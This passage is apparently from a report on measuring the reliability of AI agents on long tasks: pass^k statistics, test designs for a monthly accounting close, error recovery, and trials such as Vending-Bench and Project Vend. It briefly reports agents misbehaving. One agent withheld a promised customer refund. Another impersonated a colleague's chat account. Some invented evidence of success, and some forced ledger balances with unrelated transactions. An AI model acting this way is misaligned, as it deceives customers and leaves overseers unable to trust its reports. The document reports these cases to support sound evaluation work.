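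pass^k matters to the owner of a company who wants twelve correct closes in a year. If failures are independent, an agent needs a success rate of 99.1% per close to have a 90% chance of a perfect year. If all its failures fall on the same one client in ten, a success rate of 90% is enough for an average pass^12 of 90%.

### What repeated runs have shown

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents repeatedly on the same tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses ordinary desktop software. Over ten runs per task, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore had mixed results on about 42% of the tasks and never solved the remaining 22%.

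They also ran three models three times on each task, then repeated the test with clearer instructions.

| Model | One run | Three out of three | Three out of three if runs were independent | Three out of three with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 38.2% |

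The actual rates for three successes are two to three times what they would be if runs were independent. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the table implies correlations of about 0.7 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.6 for Kimi 2.5. So the 0.7 in the worked example is realistic, at least for this kind of work.

Clearer instructions helped all three models, but the researchers wrote them with the help of the scoring program, so they knew exactly what it would accept. An owner who asks for "the usual report" can't write instructions that way. A tester who adds such detail to the request would measure reliability on an easier task than the one the model would face in daily use.

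Some of the variation arises because language models pick each word partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness for three smaller models. The rate of three successes rose for two and fell for the third, from 22% to 17%, and all three models still failed some tasks they had solved before. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%. A tester therefore can't make an agent repeatable through its settings alone, and should test with the settings customers will use.

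*ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematical planning of schedules, routes and the like. One agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried each of 107 tasks three times. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time, and its average success rate was 27%. The counts imply that the correlation between attempts at the same task was about 0.5 for both easy and medium tasks, but less than 0.2 for hard ones. The agent solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only one all three times, so a single success on a hard task was mostly luck.

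*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) suggests checking for such correlation by comparing the measured pass^k with the single-run rate raised to the power k. On *ORAgentBench*'s easy tasks, the single-run rate was 39.6%, which would give a 6% chance of three successes in three runs if the runs were independent. The measured figure was 22%, so those runs don't count as independent evidence.

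#### The τ-bench family

In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, and pass^k, which measures how often an agent completes the same task in all k runs. GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the newest member of the family, is closer to the accounts example. It has 97 customer service tasks for an invented bank, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a transaction. The agent has to find the rules, and some of its tools, in 698 documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database is in the right state at the end. In the March 2026 results, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks in one run, and no agent completed more than 13.4% of tasks in all four runs. When the researchers gave agents the necessary documents, the best single-run rate was still below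 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

Scores have since about doubled. When Sierra, the company behind the test, evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, the best agent completed about 37% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 second with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 third with 50.5%. If the test still has 97 tasks, the gap between first and third place is less than one task. The standard error of a single pass through the tasks would be about five percentage points, so the scores don't show which of the three is best. Artificial Analysis doesn't report pass^4, so it is unclear whether agents have also become more consistent.

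Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* addresses that question for slightly older models. It covers 15 agents on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. According to *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the study, each agent attempted each task five times with differently worded instructions. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The newest additions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, continued this pattern.

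The tracker's measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, so a task scores 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent with 16.7% accuracy therefore scores 0.80, almost the same as the 0.83 of an agent with 74.6% accuracy. The score can also rise slowly while the share of tasks an agent always completes rises a lot. For the 90% reliability claim, pass^k is more useful because only successes raise it.

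#### Four successes in a row on METR's tasks

The same gap can be expressed in task length. Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 times shorter than the single-run horizon. An agent with a 16-hour single-run horizon would therefore have a horizon of about seven hours for four successes in a row. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, making up the difference would take a little over five months.

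The horizon for four successes would be about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent and its success fell with the slope of 0.84 that Barry's figures imply. The actual penalty is smaller because many failures happen on tasks that the agent nearly always fails. This penalty is for the 50% horizon, and METR's data are too sparse to show what it would be at 90%.

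### Why 99% is out of reach and 90% is not

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR explained that nobody can fit a 99% horizon with the present tasks, because it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If the tasks were too similar, the suite might omit the kind of task that makes the agent fail in real use. The figure of 300 matches the calculation above, since showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 successes and no failures.

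To measure a 99% horizon, far fewer than 1% of those tasks can be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR's two-parameter curve is another obstacle. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks, but METR has too few to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

The required sample is about ten times smaller at 90%. METR's current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so an agent that solved each of them in a single run would just meet the 29-run standard, if the tasks were independent and a fair sample of the work in question. If it failed one task, it would fall short, because the standard would rise to 46 runs.

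Faulty tasks can sharply reduce a capable agent's chance of passing. If 5% of the closes are impossible, an agent that succeeds on 95% of the possible ones scores about 90% on average, and its chance of passing the 179-run test falls from 81% to about 6%. Trying out every close beforehand therefore improves a capable agent's chances more than adding dozens of runs.

Kwa's objection to the curve applies almost as much at 90% reliability as at 99%, but it doesn't apply when a tester directly counts successes on eight-hour tasks.

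### Deciding when to stop

The 5% limit holds only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A tester might instead check the results after 29 closes and announce success if there are no failures, or otherwise continue to 46 closes, allowing one failure in total, then to 61, allowing two, and then to 76, allowing three. Each of these tests is sound by itself, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% has about a 10% chance of passing at one of the four points, twice the intended risk.

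Repeating the whole test has the same effect. If a company puts five versions of its agent through separate 29-run tests, and each version has a true success rate of 90%, there is a 21% chance that at least one passes. The tester should therefore publish every test it starts, including those that fail.

A test can stop as soon as its outcome is certain. In the 179-run test, an agent can no longer pass after its twelfth failure. An agent with a true success rate of 80% reaches that point after 60 runs on average, so only agents close to or above the standard need the full 179.

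The sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s also lets an agent pass early. The tester keeps a running total that starts at zero, adding 0.054 for every success and subtracting 0.693 for every failure. These steps are the natural logarithms of each result's probability at a true success rate of 95% divided by its probability at 90%. The agent passes when the total reaches 2.77 and fails when the total falls to −1.56.

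An agent with no failures passes after 52 closes, and each failure adds about 13 more. The test takes about 115 closes on average if the true rate is 95%, and about 65 if it is 90%, by Wald's approximation. It keeps the risk of wrongly passing a 90% agent at about 5% and gives a 95% agent about the same chance of passing as the 179-run test. But if the results stay borderline, the test can take far more than 179 closes, so the tester can't know the number in advance. The accountants also have to score each close before the tester decides whether to continue, whereas they can review a fixed set in any order.

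### A test design for the monthly close

The accounting firm from the earlier example has 400 suitable clients. The design below assumes that a pilot has suggested a true rate of around 95%.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Before the first run, the tester publishes the population, the scoring sheet, the number of closes and the pass mark. The agent's model version, software, instructions and permissions stay the same throughout. If the developer changes any of them, the test starts again with new closes.

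2. **Draw the closes.** The tester draws 179 clients at random, then one month for each from those after the model's release. Another 20 clients, in random order, serve as reserves for runs that are void because the test itself broke down.

3. **Run the agent once on each close.** The tester spreads the runs over several weeks, so that a single server fault can't spoil many of them, and restores the records and messages before each run.

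4. **Score without labels.** The accountants also receive 40 closes by the firm's own bookkeepers and 40 with a planted mistake, without knowing which is which. At four hours each, reviewing all 259 takes 1,036 hours.

5. **Apply the pass mark.** The agent passes with 11 failures or fewer. The tester stops at the twelfth.

6. **Repeat the failures.** Once the verdict is in, the agent tries each failed close five more times, on different days. This adds at most 55 runs and 220 hours of review if the agent has passed, and it doesn't change the score.

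7. **Check the human times.** Time sheets provide the incumbents' times for all 179 closes. Two outside bookkeepers each work through a random 60 of them, which takes 960 hours if a close takes them eight hours.

8. **Report the counts.** The tester publishes the number of successes, failures and void runs, the lower confidence limit, and separate results for tidy and messy records.

The review and the timings add up to 2,216 hours, somewhat less than METR spent on timings for its original suite. That total doesn't include preparing the records or paying people to play the colleagues.

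Rerunning only the failed tasks gives an estimate of the correlation, ρ, with few extra runs. If q is the agent's overall failure rate, the share of reruns that fail should be about q + ρ(1 − q). With a failure rate of 5%, that share is 5% if failures are independent and about 72% if ρ is 0.7.

Suppose the agent fails 8 of the 179 closes. Its success rate is 95.5%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 92%, so it passes. In the 40 repeated runs it fails 27 times, which implies a correlation of about 0.66. This means most of its failures come from particular clients, and the firm can look for what those clients have in common. If it had failed only two of the 40, the failures would be close to random, and leaving out particular clients wouldn't help.

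## Finding where long runs go wrong

Repeated runs can show that an agent keeps failing the same clients' closes, but not what went wrong. A developer also can't tell from a success rate whether an improvement will carry over to longer work. Suppose an agent's success rate on the monthly close rises from 80% to 90%. The gain probably carries over to a week-long year-end close if the agent now notices more of its own mistakes, but it means little there if the developer fixed the agent's sales tax calculation. A tester has to examine individual runs to tell which happened.

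### Marking the first error that mattered

The log should contain every action, its result, any reasoning the agent wrote down, and the state of the accounts after each step. For each failed close, the tester traces the fault the accountants found back to the step that caused it. If an agent sends a wrong reminder in the afternoon, the cause may be a €4,000 payment it misplaced at nine that morning. The tester then records whether anything in the log contradicted the error, whether the agent noticed the error, and whether the agent fixed it in time.

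*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applied a protocol of this kind to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

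A language model did this annotation, on runs from older systems that answer questions or write programs. People had already labelled 88 of the runs, and the model chose a step within one step of theirs in 59% of those. It chose an earlier step than they did in 37 of the 88, partly because the definitions differ. The people marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while the model marked the earliest deviation that led to it. A false assumption in a plan and the later action based on it can both count as the step where a run went wrong.

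A tester can check by experiment whether the suspected step mattered. They restore the accounts and the agent's history to just before that step, then let the agent continue five times with the step corrected and five times with the original error. If most of the corrected runs pass and most of the others fail, the step mattered.

The log should also cover the software around the model. In one collection, the model provider's content filter stopped 26 of 58 runs, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's annotators had blamed an agent for each of those failures.

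### Small errors that accumulate

The simplest cause of failure in long runs is a small chance of error at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolates this cause with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of words paired with numbers. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

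If errors are independent and never corrected, a model that is 99% accurate per step has a 90% chance of completing about 10 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 105. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore let the model complete tasks about ten times longer.

Models that reason before answering do far better on this task. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answered without written reasoning, added no more than six.

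*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* used a task closer to an agent's work. The agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each link with a tool to find the next. The table gives the success rates of four of the nine models at different chain lengths.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
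| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B solved 87% of the 8-step chains. At the same error rate per step, it would have solved about 75% (0.87²) of the 16-step chains. It solved 13%, so errors accumulating at a constant rate don't explain the whole drop. Across the study's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. All nine models were small or old by late 2026, so the success rates themselves are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

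### Earlier mistakes that make new ones likelier

One explanation is that a model treats its own earlier answers as a pattern to continue. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varying the share that were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long history, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right. But even these became less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

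When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, the effect disappeared, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training had rewarded these models for succeeding, or because the models could no longer see their earlier reasoning and so worked out each turn afresh. Telling models to recheck their previous answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context, the text a model can take into account at once. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

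It is less clear how much this matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues used other researchers' notes on failed runs to estimate that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks looked similar. However, an agent that repeats a mistake may be stuck on a step it can't do. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested newer models on spatial reasoning problems after earlier wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, success on a problem without the wrong answers barely predicted success with them (a correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the wrong answers had less effect on the newer model when it could normally solve the problem, though its results still changed.

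Deleting mistakes from the agent's history can make them harder to fix. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments with artificial histories had no outside environment, so they couldn't separate the agent's record of a mistake from the mistake's lasting effects. In the monthly close, a misplaced payment stays in the ledger after the developer deletes the step from the agent's history, and the agent loses its best clue that something needs fixing.

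### Losing earlier information

A long close also requires the agent to carry information forward, such as a colleague's explanation from the first hour or the number of payments still unmatched. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested several such demands separately in a 400-step ledger task. At each step, the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to add the numbers, keep count of the records, and say whether the code had appeared before. The main experiments used 20 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small model, without reasoning.

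The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, and its rate of arithmetic mistakes changed little. But its chance of a first mistake in spotting repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It had little trouble with repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, but in the second half it missed 20 of 80 repeats from 150 steps earlier. It also began to report new records as repeats. An agent with this weakness could pay a duplicate bill late in the month even if it caught one in the first week.

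Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every step, and the model lost count in all 20 runs. When Serval instead planted a wrong count once, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding it of the correct count before every step corrected the model's count within two steps. With the irrelevant text, the same reminders prevented every counting error over 200 steps, compared with errors in 15 of 20 runs without the reminders. After a single reminder following the first mistake, the count recovered and stayed right in only 4 of 15 runs.

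The reminders came from test software that had the right answer. In the monthly close, the agent's software could read the number of unmatched payments from the ledger before each step, but it couldn't use that count to detect a payment matched to the wrong invoice. Larger models also had less trouble with repeated records. Late in the run, Qwen3-8B's error rate was 28 times Qwen3-32B's.

Shortening the history has had opposite effects in different experiments. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept a running total for longer when they saw only the most recent turns. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by 50% with a shortened one. Keeping a running total requires only the latest value, but other tasks may need information that the shortened history leaves out.

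### A wrong assumption at the start

Agents can also carry out a bad plan correctly. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised them. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble didn't appear until around step 16.

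The most common cause, in 31% of failed runs, was an assumption the agent hadn't verified. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before discovering the problem at step 23. Missing knowledge accounted for 24% of failed runs, and in another 15% the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement.

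An agent closing the accounts might assume that the company owes sales tax when it sends an invoice, although this company owes it only when the customer pays. Its entries would be consistent, but the tax would be wrong. Restoring a saved copy of the work might not help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

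A second model can watch for such errors, but it needs to be given the task's requirements. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether they were already past recovery. It recognised 18% of the unrecoverable cases when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the requirements. It rarely flagged a problem before recovery became impossible.

The agents in this study used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Stronger agents may fail for different reasons, so a tester should count the causes of failure again for each new agent.

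### Declaring the work done without checking

Several models from 2026 still fail to check their work. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents customer service tasks for a simulated airline. When an agent tried to change a reservation, the software reported success but left it unchanged. The agent could discover this by reopening the reservation.

In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw the unchanged reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna looked at the reservation before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not look in any of its 30 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 looked in time in only 1 of 27.

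Small details of the software strongly affected this habit. He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted four of the agents to look at the reservation again. Without it, those agents looked again in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never in time. They relied on the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76.

Reopening the accounts before locking the month takes a minute and can catch an expensive error, even though it is often reasonable to trust a message that reports success, as a human bookkeeper usually would. The tester should therefore look in the log for a check of the actual records, because an agent's statement that it has checked is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that agents invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually once the run could no longer be recovered.

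### The same close at one, two, four and eight hours

Comparing different one-hour and eight-hour tasks can't separate the effects of length and difficulty, because the longer tasks may also contain harder steps. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) varied length and step complexity separately, using artificial tasks and seven open models. Performance fell by 63% when length increased from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and by 40% when the individual steps were made more complex.

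A tester can keep the work constant by dividing the same eight-hour close in different ways. In one version, the agent does the whole close in a single run. In the others, it does two four-hour parts, four two-hour parts or eight one-hour parts, and the tester gives it correct accounts and a fresh history at the start of each part. The agent passes a version only if it gets every part right.

The tester takes the correct accounts for each starting point from a finished human close. The agent also gets handover notes on what colleagues have said so far, which it would already know in the full run. People should also try the parts to confirm that they take about one, two and four hours. With 40 closes, the test needs 600 runs, but software can score many of the short parts against the human close.

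Suppose two agents each pass 24 of 40 full closes:

| Agent starts from correct accounts | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 36 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Every two hours | 35 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Every four hours | 31 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Only at the beginning | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

Agent A can do each part but gets worse when it has to continue from its own work, so its developer should look at memory and at the effects of earlier mistakes. Better results on one-hour tasks would barely improve its full closes. Agent B fails just as often with fresh starts. If it always fails in the same part, such as foreign currencies, that part is too hard for it. If its failures are scattered, it makes small errors at a steady rate and doesn't repair them.

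An agent could also do better in the full run than in the separate one-hour parts, because in the full run it can correct an early mistake later. When the parts are scored separately, the agent fails the part where it made the mistake.

This test compares lengths without relying on the disputed mathematics of hazard rates. The 12-close difference for agent A is unlikely to be luck, because a gap that large in either direction would occur at most about 1% of the time if length made no difference.

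### Planting a fault partway through

To measure recovery, a tester can plant a known fault and see what the agent does. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did this in 1,920 trials with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Some faults produced an error message, and others returned a plausible but wrong value. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an error message but only 59% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so part of the 59% may be false alarms.

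The models with extended reasoning noticed fewer faults than their counterparts without it but changed their next action more often, and both groups recovered about equally often. Kraishan also told two of the models to check every result, but this made no clear difference.

Trials without a fault are essential for comparison, because even without one, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time. After a wrong value, the rate was 60%, which suggests that the wrong value did little harm. But the comparison covered only stored data, so it would miss a wrong value that the agent passed on in a report.

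For the monthly close, the tester could run each of 30 closes four times, once without a fault and once with each fault in the table.

| Planted fault | When | How the agent could find it | What counts as repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank download stops with an error message | First hour | The message itself | All transactions are in the accounts, each once |
| The software shows a supplier's bill as €1,900 when it is €1,090 | Third hour | The original bill and the bank payment | The agent records €1,090 |
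| The software confirms the wages entry but doesn't save it | Sixth hour | The ledger contains no such entry | The wages are in the accounts once, before the agent locks the month |

Before the test, a person with the same permissions as the agent confirms that they can find each fault in time. The tester restores the original records between runs and separately reports any run in which the agent never reached the planted fault. For the other runs, the tester records when the agent noticed the fault, whether it had already relied on the false information, and whether it repaired the fault before an irreversible step. The accountants then score the whole close as usual.

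Suppose the agent passes 27 closes when there is no fault, 26 when the download fails and 18 when the wages are left unsaved. That is one fewer pass with the failed download and nine fewer with the unsaved wages. If the agent repaired the wages in 20 of the 30 runs, its recovery rate for that fault is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 81%.

After making a mistake, an agent may still be relying on the false assumption behind it, a problem that planted faults don't reproduce. The tester should therefore also restart the agent from points just after its own errors in earlier runs. These errors should come from both successful and failed runs, because using only failed runs would make recovery look rarer than it is. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs.

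### How much recovery changes the result

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often and how quickly agents recover from their own errors. Two language models drafted the labels, and three researchers checked every one. On tasks with ordinary desktop software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66%. Successful repairs took a median of two steps, but the longest took 78. GPT-5 repaired 33% of its errors on web tasks, but some repairs may have gone unrecorded because the logs for these tasks had no screenshots.

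Repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every recorded error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none.

A simple model shows why. Call an error serious if it fails the task unless the agent repairs it in time. If an agent makes λ serious errors per task on average, and repairs each with probability r, independently of the others, then

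chance of success = e^(−λ(1 − r))

| Serious errors expected per task | 66% repaired | 90% repaired | 95% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 3 | 36% | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 1 | 71% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

With ten serious errors expected per close, the agent has to repair about 99% of them to complete 90% of closes. If it repaired 95%, it would complete only 61%. To complete 90% of closes at Claude Sonnet 4.5's repair rate of 66%, it could make no more than about three serious errors in every ten closes.

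The model assumes that repairs are independent. If the errors an agent misses share a cause, they tend to fall in the same closes, so, at the same average repair rate, more closes succeed than the table shows. Late repairs don't count towards r. If the agent corrects the €4,000 payment only after it has sent the wrong reminder, the accounts are right but the close still fails.

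## Evidence from long trials and real work

Testing an agent on single monthly closes doesn't show how its errors affect later months. To study continuing work, some researchers have had an agent run a small business for weeks or for a simulated year. AI companies have also begun to publish how often agents finish the work that the companies' own staff give them.

### A simulated vending business

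In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets the prices. Each decision is simple, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens, so the agent has to keep track of orders and deliveries for a very long time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with about $840 for a person who played for five hours. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that every model had runs that derailed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and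 tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's context filled up, so lost information can't be the whole explanation.

Average profit is a poor measure of reliability, because someone who owns one machine gets only one run, and it could be the one that ends with an email to the FBI. A tester should set a minimum result in advance and count the runs that reach it.

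Andon Labs released a harder edition, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It covers a full simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro ended the year with about $5,500 on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended it with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Claude Opus 4.6 also made some of its money dishonestly. It told a customer that a refund was coming, then decided not to pay it. That alone would fail the run under the scoring sheet for the monthly close, but it raises a score based on the bank balance.

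An agent can run for a long time on a short task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A competent agent would have finished much sooner.

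### A real shop

In March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the goods, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack of a soft drink, sold metal cubes below cost, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

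The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also set the one-hour milestone on METR's tasks. The agent failed at work made up of decisions far shorter than its time horizon, such as whether to sell a $15 pack of drinks for $100, which takes a person seconds to decide. It failed partly because its customers, mostly Anthropic staff, enjoyed talking it into bad deals. Few benchmark tasks include people who push back, but a monthly close can, for instance when a colleague insists that a private dinner was for business.

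Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools for looking up costs and customers, and a second agent as manager. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The models and tools changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a version of the shop in their newsroom, still persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000.

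### Twelve closes in a row

The test closest to the bookkeeping example is *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025), in which Penrose, an accounting software start-up, gave agents the financial records of a real software company and had them close its books month after month, then compared the results with an accountant's. Several models stopped partway through the first month. The best, from the Claude 4 and Grok 4 families, stayed within about 5% of the accountant's figures in the early months, but errors built up until their balances were off by more than 15%. When balances didn't match, agents sometimes brought in unrelated transactions to make them match.

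Those models are well over a year old, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to agents of late 2026, but the pattern is more useful. A correct first month is weak evidence that the twelfth will be correct, because the agent starts January with clean books and each later month with books it has kept itself.

A tester can measure this by running each company's year twice, once with the agent continuing from its own accounts and once with correct balances restored at the start of every month. If the agent passes 11 of 12 closes with restored balances and 6 of 12 without them, most of its failures in the unrestored run come from inherited errors. By the 29-run standard, showing that an agent completes a whole year correctly 90% of the time takes at least 29 companies, or 348 closes, without a failure.

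### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed records of real use. In November 2026 it estimated how often agents had completed its researchers' tasks without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The last two rows below come from fitting a log-logistic curve to the two time bands, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical task lengths.

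| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two- to four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four- to eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon in OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but that estimate is far less certain. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 or 10 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

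Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 35% of those that involved launching them. Both are operational work, but a launch changes something and commits expensive computers, which may explain the difference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for three broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. None of these three rates is near 90%, even though the categories aren't limited to eight-hour tasks.

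#### How OpenAI estimated success and human time

In OpenAI's September report, a classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked. The report used an estimate of the time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty. Nobody timed people on these tasks or had experts grade each result. The report also left out tasks whose outcome OpenAI couldn't determine. The November comparison uses an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two reports don't form one continuous series.

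Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort the measured success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can't decide on 20% of tasks, and the agent succeeds on 35% of the rest. The true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 48%, if they all succeeded. Researchers may be less likely to return to a session that went badly, which would leave more failures than successes without a clear outcome.

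The classifier can also count failed tasks as successes. If it did this for one failed task in ten and never rejected a good one, a measured success rate of 35% would correspond to a true rate of about 28%. Results from another test suggest that this is a real risk. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators gave it, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. That work was mostly design, where a judge has to open and inspect a 3D model or a drawing in the right software. Code that either runs or crashes is easier to judge, so OpenAI's error is probably smaller. OpenAI could measure it by having its researchers grade a random sample of the same sessions.

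#### Useful at 35%

OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail most of their longer tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The median researcher's usage in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

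This makes sense where failed attempts do little harm. If an agent succeeds on 35% of six-hour tasks and checking a result takes half an hour, each attempt saves 1.6 hours of work on average. Researchers can also run several agents at once, and four independent attempts at that rate produce at least one success 82% of the time. Neither benefit carries over well to the monthly close, where failed attempts can do harm. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that an agent is reliable enough for operational work.

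### Successes that needed help

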